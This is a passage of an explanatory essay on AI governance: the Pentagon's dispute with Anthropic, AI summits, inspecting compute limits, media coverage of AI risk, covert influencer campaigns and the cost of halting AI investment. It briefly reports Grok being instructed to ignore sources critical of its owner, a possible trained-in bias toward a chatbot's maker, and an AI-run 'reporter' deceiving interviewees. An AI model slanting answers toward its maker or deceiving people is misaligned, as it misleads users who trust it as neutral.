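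On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would build in restrictions on work the contract allowed (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though other agencies may still buy it. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)).

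The Pentagon had a fair point about control, since voters elect governments, not AI companies, and an army cannot plan around software that might refuse a lawful task. But it could have chosen another supplier, as Lin said it was free to do. Seventeen former security officials from both parties' administrations told the appeals court that no company could keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They added that excluding Anthropic could leave the government without access to advanced AI while it competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

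According to Bessent, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That is close to one of the two limits for which the administration had punished Anthropic.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also met regularly to discuss AI, and the meetings' names have changed along with their purpose. The first was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to study the risks together but set no limits. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define levels of risk they would not accept. China did not sign the statement that ministers issued there.

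The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was largely about investment. France announced €109 billion in AI investment, and US Vice President JD Vance said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not, and Britain complained that the statement contained too little on national security. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that offered only voluntary initiatives and focused on sharing AI's benefits.

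Rivalry with China was only one cause of the drift. The United States had also changed presidents, and the French and Indian hosts both wanted investment. Still, the United States and China have lately made more progress with each other than at the summits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it.

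### What inspectors would have to check

An incident channel lets one government warn another, but a limit on AI development would require each to check whether the other was cheating. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a possible system. Barnett is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. Monitors would have to tell forbidden training from permitted uses without exposing everything else a computer was doing. If neither side trusted the monitors, both could switch off their chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose all the useful work the chips were doing.

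Training is the most practical stage to police because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Later stages are much harder to police. The weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, so no state could prove that it had deleted every copy. States may also refuse to open military data centres to inspectors, and governments already cannot track some chips.

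Better methods would also weaken the limit. They are estimated to cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years at the low estimate, and less than one at the high estimate. A lasting agreement would therefore have to restrict some research too, perhaps through regular interviews with researchers. Secret work by a state would still be hard to rule out.

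Bitter rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union kept inspectors outside each other's missile plants for 13 years. A later treaty, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Those inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China joined neither treaty, but China and the United States have both admitted international inspectors to chemical plants under a convention in force since 1997.

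The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. An AI agreement without inspections could fail the same way. Inspectors would find AI chips easier to track because, like missiles, they are expensive and come from a few known factories. A trained model is harder to control because, as with a germ, anyone who has it can copy it. Inspectors would therefore have a far better chance if an agreement came before anyone had trained the model it was supposed to forbid.

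## How do news and social media treat AI risk?

A treaty with inspectors, like a domestic law, needs politicians who think it is worth their time, and they learn much of what voters are thinking about from the news. Most people have never seen AI do anything more alarming than make a mistake in a chat window, so they learn about catastrophic risk from journalists and people they follow on social media. Until recently, most news and social media coverage of AI concerned companies, products and everyday harms. Newsroom economics can explain much of this, but companies and campaigners have also spent money, some of it secretly, to influence what people read and watch.

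### Why a launch is easier to cover than a risk

A product launch is easy to report. The company picks the date, supplies the pictures, offers an executive to quote and explains why the product matters, so a reporter can file the story in an hour or two. Finding out whether the company properly tested the same model for dangerous abilities might take weeks, an independent expert and a source inside the company. An editor with few reporters and a site to fill every day will run far more stories about launches than investigations, even if nobody in the newsroom wants to help the industry.

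Companies also choose which reporters can try a model early and interview the chief executive, and a reporter with a record of hostile stories may lose both opportunities to a rival. Employees are the main alternative source, but cases such as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may discourage them from talking.

Conflict and novelty draw readers, so extravagant promises and fears about AI get more attention than slow, uncertain risks. If the chance of losing control of AI rose from 4% to 5% over a year, there would be no particular day on which that was news. The Hugging Face hack was a specific event that the media could cover. In the weeks of coverage that followed, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the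 Leading the Future Super PAC*, his message had more than 100 million views on X within a day. AI insiders had heard the same warning for years, but his resignation was something new to report.

### How coverage sets the agenda

The classic study of agenda-setting by the news took place during the 1968 US presidential election. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, then compared the answers with how much space the news gave each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. That match alone can't show that the news influenced voters, because editors might have been following their readers. In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder tested whether coverage changes people's priorities by showing volunteers altered newscasts for several days. People who saw extra stories about a problem, such as weak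 national defences, came to rate it as more important.

Coverage can therefore raise an issue's salience without changing anyone's opinion of it. This matters for AI because public opinion already favours caution, but the issue's salience is low. Politicians also influence coverage, since reporters cover their speeches and hearings.

AI gets a lot of news coverage. The European Commission's research centre, JRC (2025), counted 293,729 articles on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. The effect of this coverage on AI risk policy depends on which parts of the subject the articles cover.

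### Whom reporters quote

In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, found that most articles started from an industry concern and that outlets tended to treat AI as a private commercial matter, which made public action seem less relevant. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles were pegged to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, more than any other group and almost twice as many as universities. The study came four years before ChatGPT, so it describes an earlier period of coverage.

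Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of the people mentioned, 61% worked in that industry and 3.5% came from civil society organisations. She also noticed that the newspaper called company insiders "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and that it often told stories as contests between heroes and villains, such as Anthropic against OpenAI or the United States against China.

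The two figures don't show a rise from 33% to 67%, because the British study counted distinct sources and Barakat counted people quoted in one American newspaper. Her figure also needs a benchmark from coverage of other industries, which she doesn't give. Reporters on the car industry, for example, presumably quote a lot of car makers.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides better evidence that sources matter. The study's coders read 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. They recorded whether each article focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people quoted had a stake in the product discussed. A university researcher who was developing the product could count as having a stake.

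| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Such people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Some of this large gap must come from the choice of story. Reporters call the maker for a story about a new product and critics for a story about a wrongful arrest, so the topic may determine both the sources and the tone. Reporters also don't have to repeat the views of the people they quote. When The New York Times quoted only interested parties, 38% of its articles still stressed costs because the journalists added their own criticism, compared with 7% at The Wall Street Journal.

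Of the articles that quoted a former company employee, 56% stressed costs, while 51% of those that quoted a current business source stressed benefits. Confidentiality agreements and dismissals therefore matter to the public as well as to the staff involved. Activists, the most critical group, appeared in only eight of the 208 articles.

### Is the coverage promotional?

Vicsek and colleagues found that grand promises about AI were rare in the three newspapers they studied. Those that appeared usually filled a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. Reporters wrote mostly about what AI was doing at the time. More than half the articles mentioned its shortcomings, and statements that it had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than hype. The Washington Post stressed costs in 50% of articles and benefits in 29%, while The Wall Street Journal stressed benefits in 58%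 and costs in 27%. The New York Times was closer to even, with slightly more on costs.

Nielsen leans towards the opposite view, citing a review of 30 published studies that found media coverage mostly evaluated AI positively and took an economic angle. Both findings can be right, because the review covered many countries and kinds of outlet, whereas Vicsek and colleagues chose three elite papers and a year when interest in AI had dipped. Their sample also ends months before the release of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about coverage during the boom that followed.

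Even so, news coverage can be skeptical of AI hype while paying little attention to risk. An article that calls AI clunky and erratic discourages readers from buying it, but may also make them less afraid of it. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass job losses. Someone who relied on these papers in 2022 would have known to doubt sales claims about AI, but would have been poorly prepared for the debate about frontier models that began a year later.

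Another criticism is that journalists treat AI as inevitable. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they too found less hype than critics assume, but they also found a recurring idea that AI's impact was unavoidable even though its course was uncertain. Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists "have ended up serving the interests of Big Tech". Readers who believe AI is inevitable may accept rules about how to live with it but will think a halt is pointless. Magalhães wants more room for people who call for "radical resistance", which is also a political position. A journalist could fairly reply that AI's arrival does look likely when several rich companies and two great powers are all building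 it.

### Which risks make the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest count of AI risks in the news. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to find and summarise every harm the articles described, and it found harms in 16,312 of them. The table gives the share of those 16,312 articles that mentioned each kind of harm. An article could mention several.

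| Kind of risk | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political deception |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, help with making weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

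The existential share is about 1,180 articles, or under 3% of all the AI articles collected. This number is approximate because the model makes labelling errors. When Allaham and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 1,060 summaries, the model had put about 15% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. The analysis leaves out the categories where the model did worst. The researchers also retrieved only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so some of the most influential newspapers are probably under-represented.

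Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy. Reporters can interview people who have lost jobs to AI or been harmed by fake videos, but not victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Counting how often outlets cover each type of AI risk hides how differently they describe it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, compared 69 American outlets by political leaning. Deliberate misuse of AI appeared in 43% of risk articles from the outlets furthest to the right and 36% of those from the left. But the right-wing outlets often meant that the government would make AI "woke" or censor conservatives, while the left-wing ones meant extremist propaganda and false claims of voter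 fraud. On the safety of AI systems, the right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control, and the left-wing ones about unreliable products with weak safeguards. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore both tell a pollster that they worry about AI misuse but want very different laws.

### Is catastrophe overplayed?

Other critics complain that journalists write too much about catastrophe. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, calls this the "AI panic". As Nielsen describes her argument, the press features speculation about human extinction because frightening stories sell, and this draws attention away from present problems such as discrimination and AI's use of energy and water.

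The counts don't support this for the average article. In the 27-country study, seven times as many articles mentioned societal risks as existential ones. Environmental harm did get little attention, as she says, but there were so few existential stories that they can hardly have crowded it out. Her complaint is stronger if it is about how prominent the existential stories are. A count gives a front-page interview about the end of humanity the same weight as a short item on a lawsuit, though many more people remember the interview. Magalhães and Smit found comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons in all three newspapers they studied.

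The figures are also dated, since they end well before the Hugging Face hack and the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. The share of coverage about catastrophe has very probably risen since October 2024, when the figures end. Whether it is now too high depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which article counts don't measure.

### Owners, customers and platforms

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live talk show about technology that runs for three hours every weekday. OpenAI (2026) promised that the show would keep its editorial independence, choosing its own guests and running its own programme. But the show became part of the company's strategy division and reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. According to Obsolete, Lehane had helped set up Leading the Future, though he says he takes no part in running it. OpenAI also wanted the hosts to help with its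 communications and marketing.

The purchase made two commentators employees of a company they cover. This could soften their treatment of OpenAI, but showing that would require comparing the show's guests and questions before and after April. Jordi Hays, one of the hosts, said when the sale was announced that the show had been critical of the industry at times, so its earlier episodes could serve as a baseline.

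News publishers have a different tie to AI companies, which buy their articles. The Associated Press, the Financial Times and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, have all licensed material to OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. A publisher might cover a customer more gently or a court opponent more harshly, so readers should know about either relationship. The payments and the lawsuit are on record, but their effect on news stories is conjecture. Barakat's sample began days after The New York Times sued, and two-thirds of the people quoted in it still came from the industry. This suggests that reporters keep quoting the same kinds of sources even when their employer is in a dispute with AI companies, though articles can quote companies without praising them.

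Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, owns The Washington Post, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Amazon already sold AI services in 2021 and 2022, when Vicsek and colleagues found the Post the most critical of the three newspapers they studied, so his ownership didn't produce friendly reporting then. In February 2025, however, Bezos announced that the Post's opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets, and the opinion editor left. His influence on the opinion pages is documented, but an effect on the paper's AI reporting is only a possibility.

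Elon Musk owns both the AI company xAI and the social network X, where much of the argument about AI takes place. In 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had changed the site's software to show Musk's posts to more people, so he owes part of his reach to owning the site. He has not always taken the industry's side, however. He supported SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

### Paid posts

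Social media is a cheaper way to shape opinion than buying a news outlet. In spring 2026, Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, paid influencers to praise American AI. The journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed the campaign in WIRED after a marketing agency, SM4, invited her to join it. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) reprints parts of her report.

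The campaign started with creators who post about family life to left-leaning audiences. One mother told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. The creators labelled such posts as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser. Agencies then offered $5,000 per TikTok video for a message about China. In the sample script, the speaker worried about China getting her children's data and ended by saying, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Viewers heard the geopolitical argument against regulation from people they followed for parenting tips.

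Build American AI's funding is less clear than that headline suggests. According to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of the WIRED story, OpenAI and Palantir both denied funding it. The Insider also found that a creator with 1.4 million followers had since edited her post to name Build American AI as her partner. Obsolete adds that in June the nonprofit's director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, and OpenAI again denied funding the group. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, donated his own money to Leading the Future.

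In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described a larger operation, in which more than 80 influencers had posted links on X for over a year. The links passed through a tracking address that only one marketing firm, Urban Legend, appears to use. The firm pays creators for the clicks they bring, so Model Republic inferred that the influencers were probably paid, though most of the posts did not disclose any payment. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI. Most of these attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the administration's policy on chips and China, and only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

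One post named Build American AI as its sponsor. Others promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks. Several promoted Nvidia's chip sales to China or its letter on open-weight AI, but that does not show Nvidia paid for them. Some posts attacked OpenAI, while at least one promoted a group that OpenAI's president helps fund, so the most likely explanation is a firm with several clients rather than a single plan.

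Lorenz also wrote *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* with Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that publishes Model Republic. The article linked Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be enemies. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "Jonathan Doomer", claimed to have quit his job to warn people about AI. Both began posting about AI on the same day. Obsolete reports that Jonathan Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman. If the link is right, people working for the industry's side had already invented a violent opponent when figures associated with the super PAC blamed that kind of language for the attacks on Altman's property.

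### The reporter who did not exist

In February 2026 a reporter named Michael Chen emailed PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. He wanted a response to an article about what he called "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. Chen later wrote to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, offering only a written interview, and Calvin passed the message to Johnston.

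Johnston (2026) concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was a piece of software. His supposed employer, The Wire by Acutus, had published 94 articles in under four months, with no named staff. A program that detects machine-written text rated 69% of them as entirely AI-generated and 28% as partly so. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's own code also suggested that it used AI, with fields for an "AI interviewer" and a button to generate a draft. The site published 42 articles that an automated editor had marked as needing revision. About 15% of the articles were about AI, and these attacked Anthropic, state regulation and safety campaigners.

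The connection to Leading the Future has several steps:

- Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to the site. The site's articles often suited Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection.
- Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client.
- The chief executive of Targeted Victory, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.

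Johnston inferred from this that the super PAC appeared to be funding the site, but he did not show a payment. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* described the links as short of conclusive proof. PauseAI overstated the evidence when it wrote that the trail seemed to lead back to OpenAI, since the best-supported links end at a consultant.

Leading the Future then supplied part of the missing evidence. In a statement quoted by Obsolete, the super PAC said it did not use the site and wrote, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article." But it also said that an outside vendor appeared to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had dismissed the vendor. Such a denial, true or not, is easy to make and hard to check when work passes through a chain of contractors.

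The site had very little influence. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that it drew almost no readers and stopped publishing after Johnston's article. It matters more as a sign of how cheap such a site has become to run. The Plagiarism Today article also notes that NewsGuard, which rates news sources, was tracking more than 3,700 AI-written news sites by 2026, up from 277 in June 2023.

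### Safety groups pay for attention too

People who fear AI now also use influencers. MeteoWeb's *La nuova onda degli "AI Doomer"* (2026), an Italian article based on reporting by The Washington Post, describes an eight-week fellowship in California that teaches online creators how to talk about AI catastrophe. The participants normally make videos about romance novels, climate change or gadgets. Safety groups have also used sponsored posts and worked with well-known figures such as the science communicator Hank Green. They aim to pressure legislators by making AI an election issue.

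The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that someone had offered her money to tell her viewers that AI would kill them. Worrall (2026) brought her claim to a wider audience in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*, on a blog best known for disputing climate science. Her account alone is much weaker evidence than the scripts and price lists from Build American AI's campaign, but it describes the same kind of offer.

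Donors worried about AI also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms and publishes Transformer, has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. Such grants can influence coverage the way company grants can influence research, by supporting people who already think the subject is important. There is no proof that this funding has made particular stories more alarming, or that OpenAI's money has affected TBPN.

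It seems fair to hold both sides to the same rule, that viewers should know who paid and a reporter's funder should have no say over the story. Build American AI's first posts broke that rule, and the Acutus emails were worse because they deceived the people being interviewed. The public record is probably lopsided, though. Groups that oppose the industry, such as the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, did much of the work of exposing the industry or publicising what others had found, and they have little reason to scrutinise their allies as closely.

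### When a chatbot delivers the news

The makers of The Wire by Acutus seem to have wanted AI systems to read it as well as people. Johnston found files on the site apparently meant to invite AI companies' software to collect its articles. This approach makes sense if people increasingly ask a chatbot instead of visiting a news site.

The tactic can work, as reporters at NPR, the American public radio network, found before the November elections. They asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, and it listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, citing the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon looked like a local paper, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes 37 such sites, run by unknown people and mostly promoting Democrats. A campaign against an AI bill could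 use the same method, though none of this concerned AI policy. It would also reach people who don't expect bias from chatbots. In a small January 2026 survey described in ScheerPost's *Frame-Checking Generative AI’s Role in Transmitting News* (2026), many people who worried about bias in traditional news regarded chatbots as neutral.

A chatbot's maker can influence its answers more easily, because it writes the chatbot's instructions. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had told its chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said a colleague had made the change without approval, and the company removed the instruction. This is a documented case of an assistant shielding its maker's owner, but the method was crude, and anyone could read the instruction once Grok revealed it. A preference that a model picked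 up in training would not appear in its instructions. To detect one, a tester would have to ask several companies' assistants the same questions about each company's scandals, many times over, and check whether each assistant went easier on its own maker than the others did.

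## Is AI becoming too embedded to restrain?

Public attention to AI comes and goes, but companies keep building. Each month they open data centres, sign long leases and find new customers, so more people would lose out under a strict rule. The historian Thomas Hughes called this kind of build-up technological momentum, after studying a much older industry.

### How electric power grew up

*Networks of Power* (Hughes, 1983) compares the spread of electricity in Chicago, London and Berlin between 1880 and 1930. Engineers in all three cities had much the same machines, but local politics produced very different systems. In Chicago, the businessman Samuel Insull bought out his rivals and built one large network. In London, local authorities protected their own small electricity works, and after the First World War the city still had dozens of suppliers running at about ten different frequencies.

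The electrical system then began to shape society. Utilities had borrowed heavily to build power stations, which cost almost as much to own when idle at night as when busy. So they promoted trams, electric motors and household appliances to increase demand in the quiet hours. Universities trained engineers for the industry, and factories rearranged their floors around electric motors. Hughes concluded that society does most of the shaping while a system is young, but that a mature system shapes society more because so much capital, skill and organisation depends on it.

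He thought a mature system could still be controlled. In 1926 Britain's Parliament set up a central board to build a national grid with a single frequency, and factories in areas that used a different one had to replace or convert their motors. The change would have been far cheaper in 1890, but nobody knew then that Britain would want a national grid.

David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. In the fight over California's SB 1047, opponents stressed that AI's harms were still uncertain, while supporters stressed that waiting would make change harder. Collingridge advised choosing options that are cheap to undo.

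Economists describe a related pattern, path dependence, in which an early choice becomes hard to abandon because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. AI researchers write software for Nvidia's chips because most other researchers use them, which gives the next researcher a reason to buy Nvidia chips too. Path dependence can explain why a technology keeps a particular form, but not why societies so seldom give up powerful technologies.

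In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition selects which technologies spread. A society that refuses a useful weapon or a more productive machine loses ground to neighbours that adopt it, until it copies them or falls under their power. Japan's rulers restricted guns for two centuries while the country was largely closed to foreigners. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan acquired Western weapons within a generation. Such an outcome can occur even if nobody wants it. But the mechanism needs strong competition and plenty of time, so it is more useful for predicting the next fifty years of AI than the next five.

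### What companies have promised to spend

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is future lease payments and $1.9 trillion is other purchases, such as equipment, construction and energy, according to IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. The count includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as on Meta's consumer devices, and leaves out existing leases and debts.

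Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) reports that in August the five companies owed about $1.09 trillion on leases that had not yet begun, so a substantial part of the spending was already locked in. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years. Hindustan Times' *The new maths* (2026) puts capital budgets for 2026 at $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, about $175 billion for Microsoft and $130–145 billion for Meta. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

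More than a billion people now use AI, but they depend on it less than these sums suggest. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans and 37% of American workers used generative AI tools in August 2025. Only 2–3% of American households pay for one, according to bank data in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026). Surveys of businesses also suggest that use remains shallow even where it is common. By Hughes's standards, AI has as much capital as a mature system, but people still use it as they would a young one.

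AI's momentum could also fade faster than electric power's. A dam lasts a century, while an AI chip falls behind newer ones within a few years, so companies must keep buying to keep up. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s and the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s both ended in busts, and by 2001 less than a tenth of the fibre laid in America was in use. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) points out that those networks still transformed the economy later. After an AI bust, the buildings and power lines would remain useful, but many of the chips would be obsolete by the time demand caught up.

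### How much US growth comes from AI?

In 2025 many people in Washington came to believe that AI was driving the American economy. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in technology and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Goldman Sachs later said that AI investment had made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026).

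Most of the gap comes from imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on chips and servers from Asia, American GDP rises by $40 million. Computing equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from abroad.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, subtracts imports quarter by quarter. In the last three months of 2025, AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 afterwards. In the first quarter of 2026 it added 0.73 points even after subtracting imports, about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth (figures from Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). The estimate can therefore change a great deal if a large shipment of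 servers arrives in December instead of January. For the second quarter of 2026, Knightley got between 36% of annual growth, on the narrowest definition, and 50%, on the broadest measure without imports. He settled on about a third, which seems the best current estimate, though the data can't separate AI servers from ordinary office computers.

Part of that third probably replaced other investment. Business investment outside technology fell year on year for six straight quarters up to early 2026, and builders in some areas can't find workers because data centres have hired them, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*.

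AI also affects spending through share prices. Technology companies make up more than 35% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and that figure excludes Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which the index classes in other sectors (CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026)). In November 2025, when the index stood at about 6,600, the research firm Capital Economics estimated that it would have been near 5,000 without AI (CBS News' *Stock market continues to fade as investors hedge against AI hype*).

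People who own shares spend a little more when share prices rise. Knightley assumes they spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, which adds about $144 billion a year to consumer spending. This overstates AI's effect because he counts the whole rise in household financial wealth since ChatGPT's release. But others think spending responds more strongly to wealth than he assumes. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if the S&P 500 fell by about 7%, leaving households no richer over the year, growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower.

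### Influence without lobbying

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business holds a privileged position in any market economy because officials need companies to invest. If companies stop investing, people lose jobs, tax revenue falls and voters blame the government. Officials can foresee this and drop a policy that would cause it, even if no executive threatens them. This influence is called structural power, and lobbying registers don't record it.

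The Spokesman-Review reports that President Trump and his advisers took the high growth estimates as proof that regulation must not hinder AI. The 92% figure was probably far too high, but that hardly matters for policy because officials act on the figure they believe.

In the week of the November 2026 elections, before any law had passed, the technology sector of the S&P 500 had its biggest one-day fall in more than six years. CNA reports that investors feared Democratic victories would slow data-centre spending. The fall looks like Lindblom's mechanism, but technology shares had already been falling for a month over the cost of the build-out. The scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang also broke in those weeks. He resigned, and the board reinstated him as chief executive 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied its members directly, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump may have acted out of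 friendship, but a president also has reason to care when one of the country's most valuable companies loses 30% of its value.

Lindblom's argument is hard to test, because a policy that officials drop leaves no record. It is also incomplete. Congress passed strict laws on pollution and workplace safety around 1970, when it needed business investment as much as it does now. And in November, several Democrats called for tighter control of the industry even as technology shares were falling.

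### What would a one-year halt cost?

Growth figures are a poor guide to the cost of stopping AI investment. A company that spends $100 billion every year adds nothing to growth in the second year, because its spending has not risen. If it stops spending, GDP falls by the domestic part of the $100 billion.

Suppose a law stopped all building and fitting-out of data centres in the United States for a year but let existing ones keep running. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) cites analysts' estimates that the five largest spenders are on course to spend about $800 billion worldwide in 2026. US GDP is about $31 trillion. The other assumptions in this table are rough guesses, chosen to show how such an estimate works.

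| Step | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Spending that stops | Three-quarters of the $800 billion would have been in the United States | $600 billion |
| Part that counts towards US output | All of the quarter spent on buildings and power, and a quarter of the value of the equipment | About $260 billion |
| Lost consumer spending | Household wealth falls by $10 trillion, and people spend 1.5 cents less for each dollar lost | $150 billion |
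| Total fall in output | The two amounts above | About $410 billion, or 1.3% of GDP |
| Loss to the Treasury | 25 cents per dollar of lost output, in lower taxes and higher benefits | About $100 billion |

The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, so with a loss of this size it would still grow, but slowly. A cautious Treasury would worry more about a financial crisis, because AI companies have borrowed heavily and lenders might panic. If a halt had a one-in-ten chance of setting off a crisis that cost a further 5% of GDP, the expected loss of output would rise to about $565 billion and the Treasury's expected loss to about $140 billion.

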